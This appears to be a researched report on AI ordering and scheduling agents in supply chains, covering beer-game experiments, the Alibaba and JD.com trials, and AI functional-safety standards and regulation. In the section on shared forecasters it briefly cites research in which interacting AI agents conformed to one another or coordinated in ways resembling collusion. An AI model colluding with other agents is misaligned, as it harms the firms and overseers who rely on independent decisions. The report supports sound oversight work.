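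*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) replaced all four players with language-model agents and compared their costs with those of 12 cohorts of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 people in all. Older models incurred about twice the students' costs. Without any special help, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students' and Qwen-3 4B's were 77% lower. The best configuration's costs were 80% lower.

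The researchers ran each set-up 30 times with the same customer demand and measured variation as the standard deviation divided by the average cost.

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
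| Qwen-3 4B with further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The percentages above imply that the students' average cost was between 5,900 and 6,900. GPT-5 mini's average cost was therefore lower than the students', but its worst run was considerably more expensive than their average.

Long and colleagues call the growth of this inconsistency "agent bullwhip". The spread between runs was small at the retailer and large at the factory, and it grew from week to week. The spread persisted even when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the agents' own decisions must have caused it.

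Voting did not help. Orders still varied widely between runs when the researchers set each one to the most common answer from 10 samples, and then from 100. They conclude that the agents lack a sound ordering rule. The agents overreact to unfilled orders and overlook goods already on the way, and because every copy has the same weakness, voting does not correct it.

Telling every agent the current customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%, which fits the theory. A five-week history with an analysis of its volatility cut costs by 69% for agents using the older GPT-4o mini, but more advanced models did worse with the history and analysis than with current demand alone.

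Further training worked best. Long and colleagues simulated batches of games and compared the costs that followed each decision with the costs that followed the same agent's decision in the same week of the other games. They then trained the model to favor decisions followed by lower costs. All four agents shared one model, so it learned from every position in the chain. When the researchers trained a separate model for each position on that position's costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They attribute the difference to feedback about the whole system. But their most successful version also scored each agent on its own costs, so the shared model may have mattered more than a shared score.

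These are simulations of one product over 25 weeks, mostly with small models. They are good evidence that an average can hide very bad runs, but they don't show that a real company would save 80%.

### Combining rules, models and people

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested inventory ordering on 1,320 tasks, 600 of which used real sales data. A conventional stock rule scored 0.445 on a normalised measure of profit, and the language model Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494. The best arrangement, at 0.538, gave the model the rule's recommendation and let it decide. The model was better at detecting sudden changes in demand and deliveries that never came, while the rule handled long, predictable delivery times better and did not treat random noise as a trend, as the model sometimes did.

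In a classroom experiment, 69 people then managed three products under different divisions of authority.

| Who recommends and who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Rule decides alone | 0.376 |
| Rule recommends, person decides | 0.466 |
| Model decides after seeing the rule's recommendation | 0.482 |
| As above, with a person giving guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |
| Model recommends after seeing the rule's recommendation, person decides | 0.534 |

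People improved the outcome when they made the final decision, partly because they caught lost deliveries that the model had missed. Occasional guidance did not help. These findings are encouraging for human approval, but the participants were making a few decisions in a game, and staff in real shops may behave differently. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment, found that store managers delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none.

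### Field results at Alibaba and JD.com

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, gave its algorithms authority in stages. At first, buyers for its Tmall shopping site could ignore the algorithms' recommendations. *AI vs. human buyers* describes a later system whose orders were final. According to Chicago Booth's *Robotic and human buyers*, algorithms took over the slow-selling products, which freed buyers to focus on the best sellers. By November 2021, the algorithms were reordering more than half of all Tmall products.

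*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the current system, in which a neural network sets a target for total stock and the order is that target minus the stock on hand and on its way. The target also scales with past and forecast sales. In tests on past data, the share of days on which products were out of stock was 10 percentage points higher when the same learning method was used without this structure. However, the structure only guides the training. Xie and colleagues note that the network could in principle learn to cancel it out, so it does not limit orders the way a safety filter limits commands.

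JD.com, another large Chinese retailer, tested a learned system on 331 snack products in September 2025, as *ORPR* (2025) reports. The table compares both companies' results with those of their previous systems.

| Trial | Basis of comparison | Average time in stock | Share of days in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, July 2024: 10% of imported products | Other imported products, before and after | 9.5 days shorter | Up 0.8 points |
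| Alibaba, April 2025: all imported products | Simulation of the old system | 1 day shorter | No clear difference |
| Alibaba, April 2025: 87% of domestic products | Simulation of the old system | 2 days shorter | No clear difference |
| JD.com, September 2025 | Similar products in the same month | 5.3 days shorter | Up 2.3 points |
| JD.com, September 2025 | Change since the previous September | 4.1 days shorter | Up 0.5 points |

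For its pilot, Alibaba chose problem products with much room for improvement, which probably explains why the gain was so much larger than in the full rollout. JD.com's managers also chose the products for their trial. The gain in availability shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.5 after allowing for the previous year, so the two groups of products may have differed from the start. *ORPR* calls the gains causal, which is too strong for a 30-day trial without random assignment.

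By October 2025, Alibaba's system managed every product the company itself sold on Tmall, or more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* considers this the clearest public case of a learned system running an entire restocking operation, but notes that nobody has independently audited the results. If each combination is reviewed once a week, the system makes more than 140,000 decisions a day, too many for people to approve one at a time as they did in the classroom.

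A retailer might test a new ordering system by switching all its products between the old and new systems each week. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) finds that such a trial typically overestimates the benefit when the two systems' forecasts differ mainly in the spread of their errors. Randomly assigning each product to one of the systems avoids this bias in large trials. Daily alternation worked for the cooling controllers that Luo and colleagues tested, but stock ordered under one system can remain on the shelf for weeks after the switch to the other.

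### Production schedules

A learned scheduler decides which products a factory makes, on which machines and in what order. Containment suits part of this task, because a schedule is much easier to check than to devise. As in Sha's sorting example, a short conventional program can confirm that no machine has two jobs at once, that the materials will be available and that machines are cleaned after making any product containing nuts.

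Planners commonly freeze the schedule for the next few days because changes become expensive once workers have mixed ingredients or cut metal. The freeze could also limit the scheduler's authority, letting it rearrange the week after next freely but requiring approval to change tomorrow's schedule. Neither safeguard catches a workable schedule that makes the wrong quantity, and constant schedule changes pass the bullwhip effect on to materials suppliers. The trials at Alibaba and JD.com covered purchasing by retailers, so they provide little evidence of how well learned schedulers perform.

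### The safeguards that remain

Order limits have the best experimental support. A spending limit in the beer game cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. The benefit for Qwen-3 4B is uncertain, because Long and colleagues report a saving of 3% in one part of their paper and 22% in another. The limit behind the 22% saving was twice total customer demand, which a real company does not know in advance. A limit that is too low will block a necessary order during a real surge. Limits also don't prevent orders that are too small, so the medicine wholesaler also needs a minimum of 1,400 boxes, counting those on the shelf and on order.

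Running in parallel means that the system calculates orders while staff continue to place their own. Replaying past demand, a related method, works better here than for the cooling controller, because customers mostly buy the same amount whoever placed the order. JD.com's replay predicted that the average time in stock would fall by 1.7 days and holding costs by 7%. In the live trial they fell by 5.3 days and 30%, although that trial covered fewer products, chosen by managers. The replay predicted the direction of the effect correctly but its size poorly. A replay also omits sales lost while a shelf was empty, which Alibaba estimates from the time when stock ran out, and it can't show how suppliers would react to different orders.

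Trials at both retailers suggest that staged authority is feasible, but neither shows that it prevented harm. A stage must also last long enough for its orders to arrive. If delivery takes 14 days, only orders placed in the first 16 days of a 30-day trial will arrive before it ends. Alibaba aims to retrain its system about every six weeks, so a 30-day stage for each new version would take up most of that version's life. Success with snacks or slow-selling products is also weak evidence of how the system would handle a medicine.

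A conventional stock rule is the obvious fallback. In the tests by Baek and colleagues, the rule alone scored about 17% less than the best combination, which roughly indicates how much performance would be lost by falling back. The switch itself can also disrupt orders. If the learned system kept 2,400 boxes on the shelf and on order, and the rule's target is 2,000, the wholesaler will order nothing for four days and its supplier will see demand drop to zero. The rule's target should therefore start at 2,400 and be lowered gradually.

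Simulated stress tests have revealed weaknesses, but they cover few kinds of disruption. The tasks by Baek and colleagues include sudden shifts in demand, late deliveries and orders that never arrive. Alibaba's training simulator assumes fixed delivery times, and Xie and colleagues warn that the system may run short of stock if actual delivery times are highly random. At JD.com, a replay of a major sales promotion showed that the learned system ordered too cautiously, because ordinary days dominated its training data. Adding a small set of decisions by human experts corrected this, but a company may have no such decisions to learn from for a port closure or a factory fire.

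The argument for checking records against physical stock comes from reasoning, not from these trials. Suppose two boxes a day disappear through theft or damage and nobody records the loss. After 300 days the record still shows a reserve of 600 boxes, but none of it is left. Sales then fall to whatever arrives each day, and the system treats this as falling demand and orders less. The fallback rule and the low-stock alarm use the same wrong record, so they fail together, like safeguards that share a faulty temperature sensor.

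Sales figures may not reveal the problem either. A product that normally sells once a week will go two weeks without a sale about 14% of the time by chance, so staff have to count the stock. Alibaba handed slow sellers like this to its algorithms first.

### When many firms use the same forecaster

If many firms buy forecasts from one company, or run their ordering agents on one language model, their mistakes may coincide. Suppose 100 retailers each order about 1,000 units a week from the same manufacturer. With separate forecasters, each order is typically wrong by 20%, but the errors are independent and largely cancel, so the total is wrong by only 2%. If the retailers all switch to a shared forecaster that is typically wrong by 5%, each would find in its own tests that its orders had become four times as accurate. But the errors would no longer cancel, so the total would also be wrong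 by 5%, and the manufacturer would face swings 2.5 times as large as before.

The arithmetic is sound, but whether real markets behave this way is conjecture. The trials at Alibaba and JD.com each involved a single retailer, and the beer game has only one firm at each stage. The supporting evidence is indirect. Language models often choose the same wrong answer, and agents built on the same model tend to fail on the same tasks. Pan and colleagues also cite research in which interacting agents conformed to one another or coordinated in ways that resembled collusion. But retailers differ in their stock, contracts and customers, and a system trained on one company's own sales, like Alibaba's, may share few errors with its competitors' systems.

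Chen, Drezner and colleagues prove a related result for ordinary forecasts. If all retailers use the same moving average and have the same delivery time, their combined orders amplify combined demand by at least as much as the formula gives for one retailer, so adding retailers does not dampen the effect.

Shortages could make matters worse. Retailers already inflate their orders when they expect a supplier to ration scarce goods by order size. If many agents reacted to the same news of a factory fire within an hour, the manufacturer might face a surge of orders before it could tell need from hoarding. This is also conjecture, but a manufacturer can prepare for it by rationing according to past sales, which removes the reward for inflated orders. It is also the only firm that sees all the orders, so it can check whether its customers' past errors rose and fell together.

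## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

An owner can combine methods freely, but an assessor who approves equipment works from written rules. As of December 2026, the rules for industrial equipment favour containment. They allow structured arguments and test results as evidence when a learned component is part of the protection, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough. The rules for cloud services mostly concern recovery and incident reporting.

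### How TR 5469 classifies AI

The main international document on the subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that gives guidance but sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508's software part lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above.

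TR 5469 classifies each use of AI by usage level, which depends on how close the AI is to the safety function, and by technology class, which depends on how far existing standards can cover the technology. The definitions below follow the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition of TR 5469, and the examples are illustrative.

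| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | A camera network stops a saw when it detects a hand |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, but without automated decisions | A network warns technicians that the trip's sensor is drifting |
| B1 | Only in the development of a function that can decide automatically | A language model drafts the trip's logic |
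| B2 | Only in the development of a function that cannot decide automatically | A language model drafts the code for an alarm display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | The cooling controller changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network forecasts electricity prices on an isolated computer |

TR 5469's example of Level C is AI that raises or lowers the number of demands on a safety system, so the cooling controller belongs in Level C even if the trip is reliable. To claim Level D, the owner would have to show that segregation and limits on the controller's behaviour keep it from affecting the trip at all.

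In Class I, engineers can develop and review the technology with existing standards. A linear formula with coefficients set by hand would qualify. In Class II, existing standards cover only part of the task, but engineers can identify additional methods for the rest. In Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. Parts of one component can belong to different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I while the trained network is in Class II or III.

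| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing methods, such as those of IEC 61508, apply | Existing methods apply with additions | No sufficient methods known |
| D | Existing methods apply | Existing methods apply | Existing methods apply |

The cooling controller could plausibly be in Class II, because engineers can compare its predictions with measured temperatures. The workload agent is harder to place there because it is built on a language model whose training data the owner has never seen. If the agent is in Class III, it has no accepted route at Level C, even though it only moves computing jobs. The owner's best option is to move it to Level D, where its class no longer matters, for instance by using the reservation program to block any job the running pumps can't cool.

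The table also limits training to development at Levels A1 to C, while a Level D system may keep learning in service. TR 5469's reason for the limit is that continuous learning gradually moves a system away from the behaviour that engineers tested. On a plain reading, the controller in *From Data to Valves* would have to meet the conditions for Level D because it learns every night.

### Evidence for a Class II component

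For Class II, TR 5469 divides the system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from the data, and producing outputs. At each stage, engineers choose the properties they want, find methods that address them, and set acceptance criteria. The cooling controller's criteria might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Stage | Desired property | Method | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
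| Data | The records cover the operating envelope | Count measured records for each band of weather and load | At least 500 in every band |
| Learning | The result does not depend on a lucky training run | Train five networks from different starting points | Predictions in critical decisions differ by less than 0.3 °C |
| Output | The predictions are accurate for commands the controller selects | Test 3,000 selected commands | No prediction is 0.5 °C or more too low |

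An overall argument must then connect these criteria to a general standard of acceptable risk, such as reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. TR 5469 includes this argument in its method and gives an assurance case as an optional way to present it, but as a technical report it can't require either. This largely settles the disagreement between Locherer et al. and Wolny et al. over the place of assurance cases in the report.

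TR 5469 also covers how to arrange the system around the AI. Egawa and Mariani describe three patterns from the draft: a conventional backup that takes over, a supervisor that keeps the AI's actions within safe limits, and redundant learned components that vote. The first two are forms of containment. Engineers use the third when they have neither a conventional backup nor known safe limits. The draft recommends making the redundant components different, for example by using separate teams and training data, but Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume that such components fail independently.

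André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, German occupational-safety experts, criticised the draft of TR 5469 in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*. (KAN represents occupational safety interests in German standardisation.) They object that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is. A camera that protects people from a slow conveyor would get the same level as one that protects them from a saw. This is only partly a flaw in TR 5469, because engineers using IEC 61508 set the SIL separately according to risk.

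Their objection to the technology classes is harder to answer. A component's class depends on whether it can comply with functional safety standards, not directly on the features of its technology. But TR 5469 exists because those standards don't cover AI. The published version keeps this definition of the classes, so two assessors who disagree about whether the available methods are sufficient could put the same network in different classes.

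### TS 22440 and the next edition of IEC 61508

The successor to TR 5469 is a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts.

| Part | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements | Draft in June 2026 |
| 2 | Guidance | Draft in June 2026 |
| 3 | Examples of application | Committee draft; comments and voting closed in April 2026 |

Part 1 is the most important change, because it sets requirements that an assessor can check a product against. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, engineers are to use Part 1 together with existing functional safety standards. It would therefore add to IEC 61508 rather than replace it. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, gives Part 2 the same scope as TR 5469. The working group includes specialists from both the AI and functional safety committees.

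The comment period on Part 3 ended on 11 April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a record from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). In June, a voting member of the working group based a webinar on a draft of the specification. The webinar notice, Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440 inside the standard* (2026), said that the content might still change. A supplier who claims compliance with a draft has therefore followed text that the committee may revise.

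The IEC has also been preparing a third edition of IEC 61508. Steimers and Bömer wrote in about 2022 that the revision made no provision for AI. The functional safety company exida has since announced a talk on how the third edition and TS 22440 interact. This suggests that engineers will find most of the AI requirements in TS 22440 and continue to use IEC 61508 for conventional equipment.

People close to the work have doubts about it. According to the exida abstract, the path to safety systems with AI is longer than expected, and it is an open question whether the proposed methods suit the task or whether crucial ones are still undiscovered. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, finds it interesting that committees are standardising safety and AI while people still debate what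 AI is. Kindermann describes the rules as something "we are working on".

Kindermann also discusses systems that some people would regulate lightly because they reduce risk by a factor of ten at most, which is less than SIL 1 requires. He has seen developers feed data into a system and cheer when it behaves well, and thinks they should first show that they have managed its requirements and versions and proved that the concept works. He expects that an engineer who used AI for safety today would have to justify the risk after an accident, though he adds that engineers may one day have to justify not using it.

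### Principles for operational technology

Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and power lines. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on using AI in these systems.

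CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions in industry and a model can invent a plausible but false answer. The guidance lists small trained models on local controllers among the established or potential uses of AI, including for keeping equipment in a known safe state, so it does not ban all learned components.

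The agencies write that "humans are responsible for functional safety". They advise owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. If a system only makes recommendations, operators can review them through the plant's existing procedure for changes. When AI directly updates control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or separate sensors to create points where a person can step in.

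This guidance is hard to apply to the cooling controller. An operator who approved every command would have to check 288 a day, and one who waited for an alarm would have less than two minutes to act. The guidance is more useful for the workload agent, whose owner could require approval for large jobs.

The advice on failures is similar to the Simplex architecture. AI should be able to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations", and owners should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They should also add AI failures to their existing safety procedures and negotiate the right to switch off AI features in the equipment they buy.

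Another recommendation is to log the AI's actions under an identity separate from that of any person or ordinary machine. If Amazon had published such a log, outsiders could have more easily judged the dispute over its agent Kiro.

The guidance is voluntary and gives no failure rates or amounts of test data. CISA and the other agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office and business computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

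### The EU's machinery law

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, to examine safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" before they are sold. It does not use the term "artificial intelligence". Wolny and colleagues, three of whom work for German federal agencies, read the quoted phrase as covering only systems that keep learning in use. On their reading, a network that its maker trains once and then freezes would not count.

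A frozen network that detects people near a machine is on a second list. Its maker can avoid using a notified body by following a harmonised standard, a European standard that gives products a legal presumption of compliance. If no such standard exists for the product, the maker needs a notified body. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) points out that IEC 61508 was not harmonised under any EU product directive, though a maker could still cite it as supporting evidence.

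The regulation relies on outside examination of the self-evolving components, but an examiner still needs criteria. Wolny and colleagues object that neither the regulation nor the AI Act explains why meeting its requirements would make a product safe. They recommend a safety case to provide that explanation.

### The AI Act and safety components

Under the EU AI Act, AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it is either a safety component or itself a regulated product, and if the product's own law also requires an independent assessment. Wolny and colleagues concluded that a person detector might no longer be high-risk once its maker could use a harmonised standard instead of an independent assessment. The European Commission rejects this reading in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It says that the maker's choice of assessment procedure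 does not change the class, and applies this to both lists in the Machinery Regulation.

Under the draft guidelines of May 2026, AI counts as a safety component if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce harm, or if its failure may endanger people or property. In the Commission's example, software that makes a household gas appliance more efficient qualifies if a malfunction could cause an explosion or release carbon monoxide.

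Likewise, the cooling controller could count because it is designed to save electricity but can ruin servers. Its owner might reply that the independent trip prevents the damage. The Commission gives this argument some support by saying that the danger must be more than theoretical in the product concerned, but it does not say how reliable the trip would have to be. A stock planner is usually outside the definition, because purely financial loss does not count.

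The AI Act covers critical infrastructure separately, in Annex III, which lists as high-risk the AI safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55, which explains the rule, describes these components as protecting people, property or the infrastructure itself without being necessary for the system to function. It gives the example of fire alarm control in cloud computing centres. On that description, AI that runs the data hall's emergency trip would be high-risk, but the everyday cooling controller and an agent that restarts failed software probably would not be.

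The EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep records, give users the information they need, and provide for human oversight. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure. These duties draw on several of the engineers' views, but the Act sets no numerical limit on failures. Makers of the infrastructure systems listed in Annex III generally assess their own compliance.

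The Digital Omnibus, an EU law that amended the AI Act, has postponed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Unchanged |
| AI Act duties for uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
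| AI Act duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The requirement for a notified body to assess machines with self-evolving safety components will therefore take effect at least 18 months before any of the AI Act's high-risk duties. Which of those duties then apply to machinery depends largely on whether the amended Act lists it in Section A or Section B of Annex I. According to the European Commission, all the high-risk requirements apply to products in Section A, which included machinery when the Commission wrote its draft guidelines. Only a few articles apply to products in Section B, and any detailed duties for them have to come from the product's own law. Machine makers should check the current annex before relying on the May guidelines.

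### Cloud services and the missing SIL

The EU's NIS2 Directive (2022) requires cloud providers to manage risks to their networks, plan for continuity and report significant incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report a month after that. Under the detailed rules from 2024, a complete outage of more than 30 minutes counts as significant. A provider with a 99.9% availability objective could therefore have to report an outage that stayed within its monthly error budget of 43.2 minutes.

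These rules reflect the site reliability engineers' emphasis on recovery. They don't limit how often an agent may take a harmful action, and incident reports alone aren't enough to determine how often one does.

Supporters of a SIL for cloud services can point to the German hotel where a Microsoft outage blocked the chlorine warnings. When a safety alarm passes through a cloud service, an engineer needs to know how often that service will be unavailable. At 99.9% availability, the service will be down for one in 1,000 alarms sent at random moments, which is at the demanding end of SIL 2. If a service's only outage in a year lasted 14.5 hours, like the one at AWS, its average unavailability would also fall within the SIL 2 band.

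But the calculation omits the controls on systematic failure and is valid only if outages are unrelated to emergencies. A proper SIL would require evidence on both points, and a buyer could demand it.

The case against giving a general cloud service a SIL is that a SIL belongs to a particular safety function and hazard. A cloud service has thousands of uses, and its provider usually doesn't know which ones protect people. Stopping the service may be safe for a payroll program but dangerous for an alarm. Cloud software also changes constantly, and IEC 61508's controls on systematic failure would slow every change, including urgent security patches. Opponents can also argue that a local alarm is much cheaper. The agencies' guidance on operational technology advises owners to ask whether a vendor's AI can work without a constant internet connection.

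The objections are convincing for whole services but weaker for small protective functions inside them. For example, a program that stops an agent from deleting a live database has one function and a clear safe state, and the demands on it can be counted. A provider could specify how often it is allowed to fail and test it separately from the agent.

Setting a SIL for the agent itself would be harder. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) suggests measuring how often an agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation and whether people can interrupt it. These measurements could support a functional safety analysis, but TR 5469 does not convert them into a SIL. By the 3/n rule, a provider would need about 30,000 representative actions, none of them unsafe, to support a claim that at most one action in 10,000 is unsafe.
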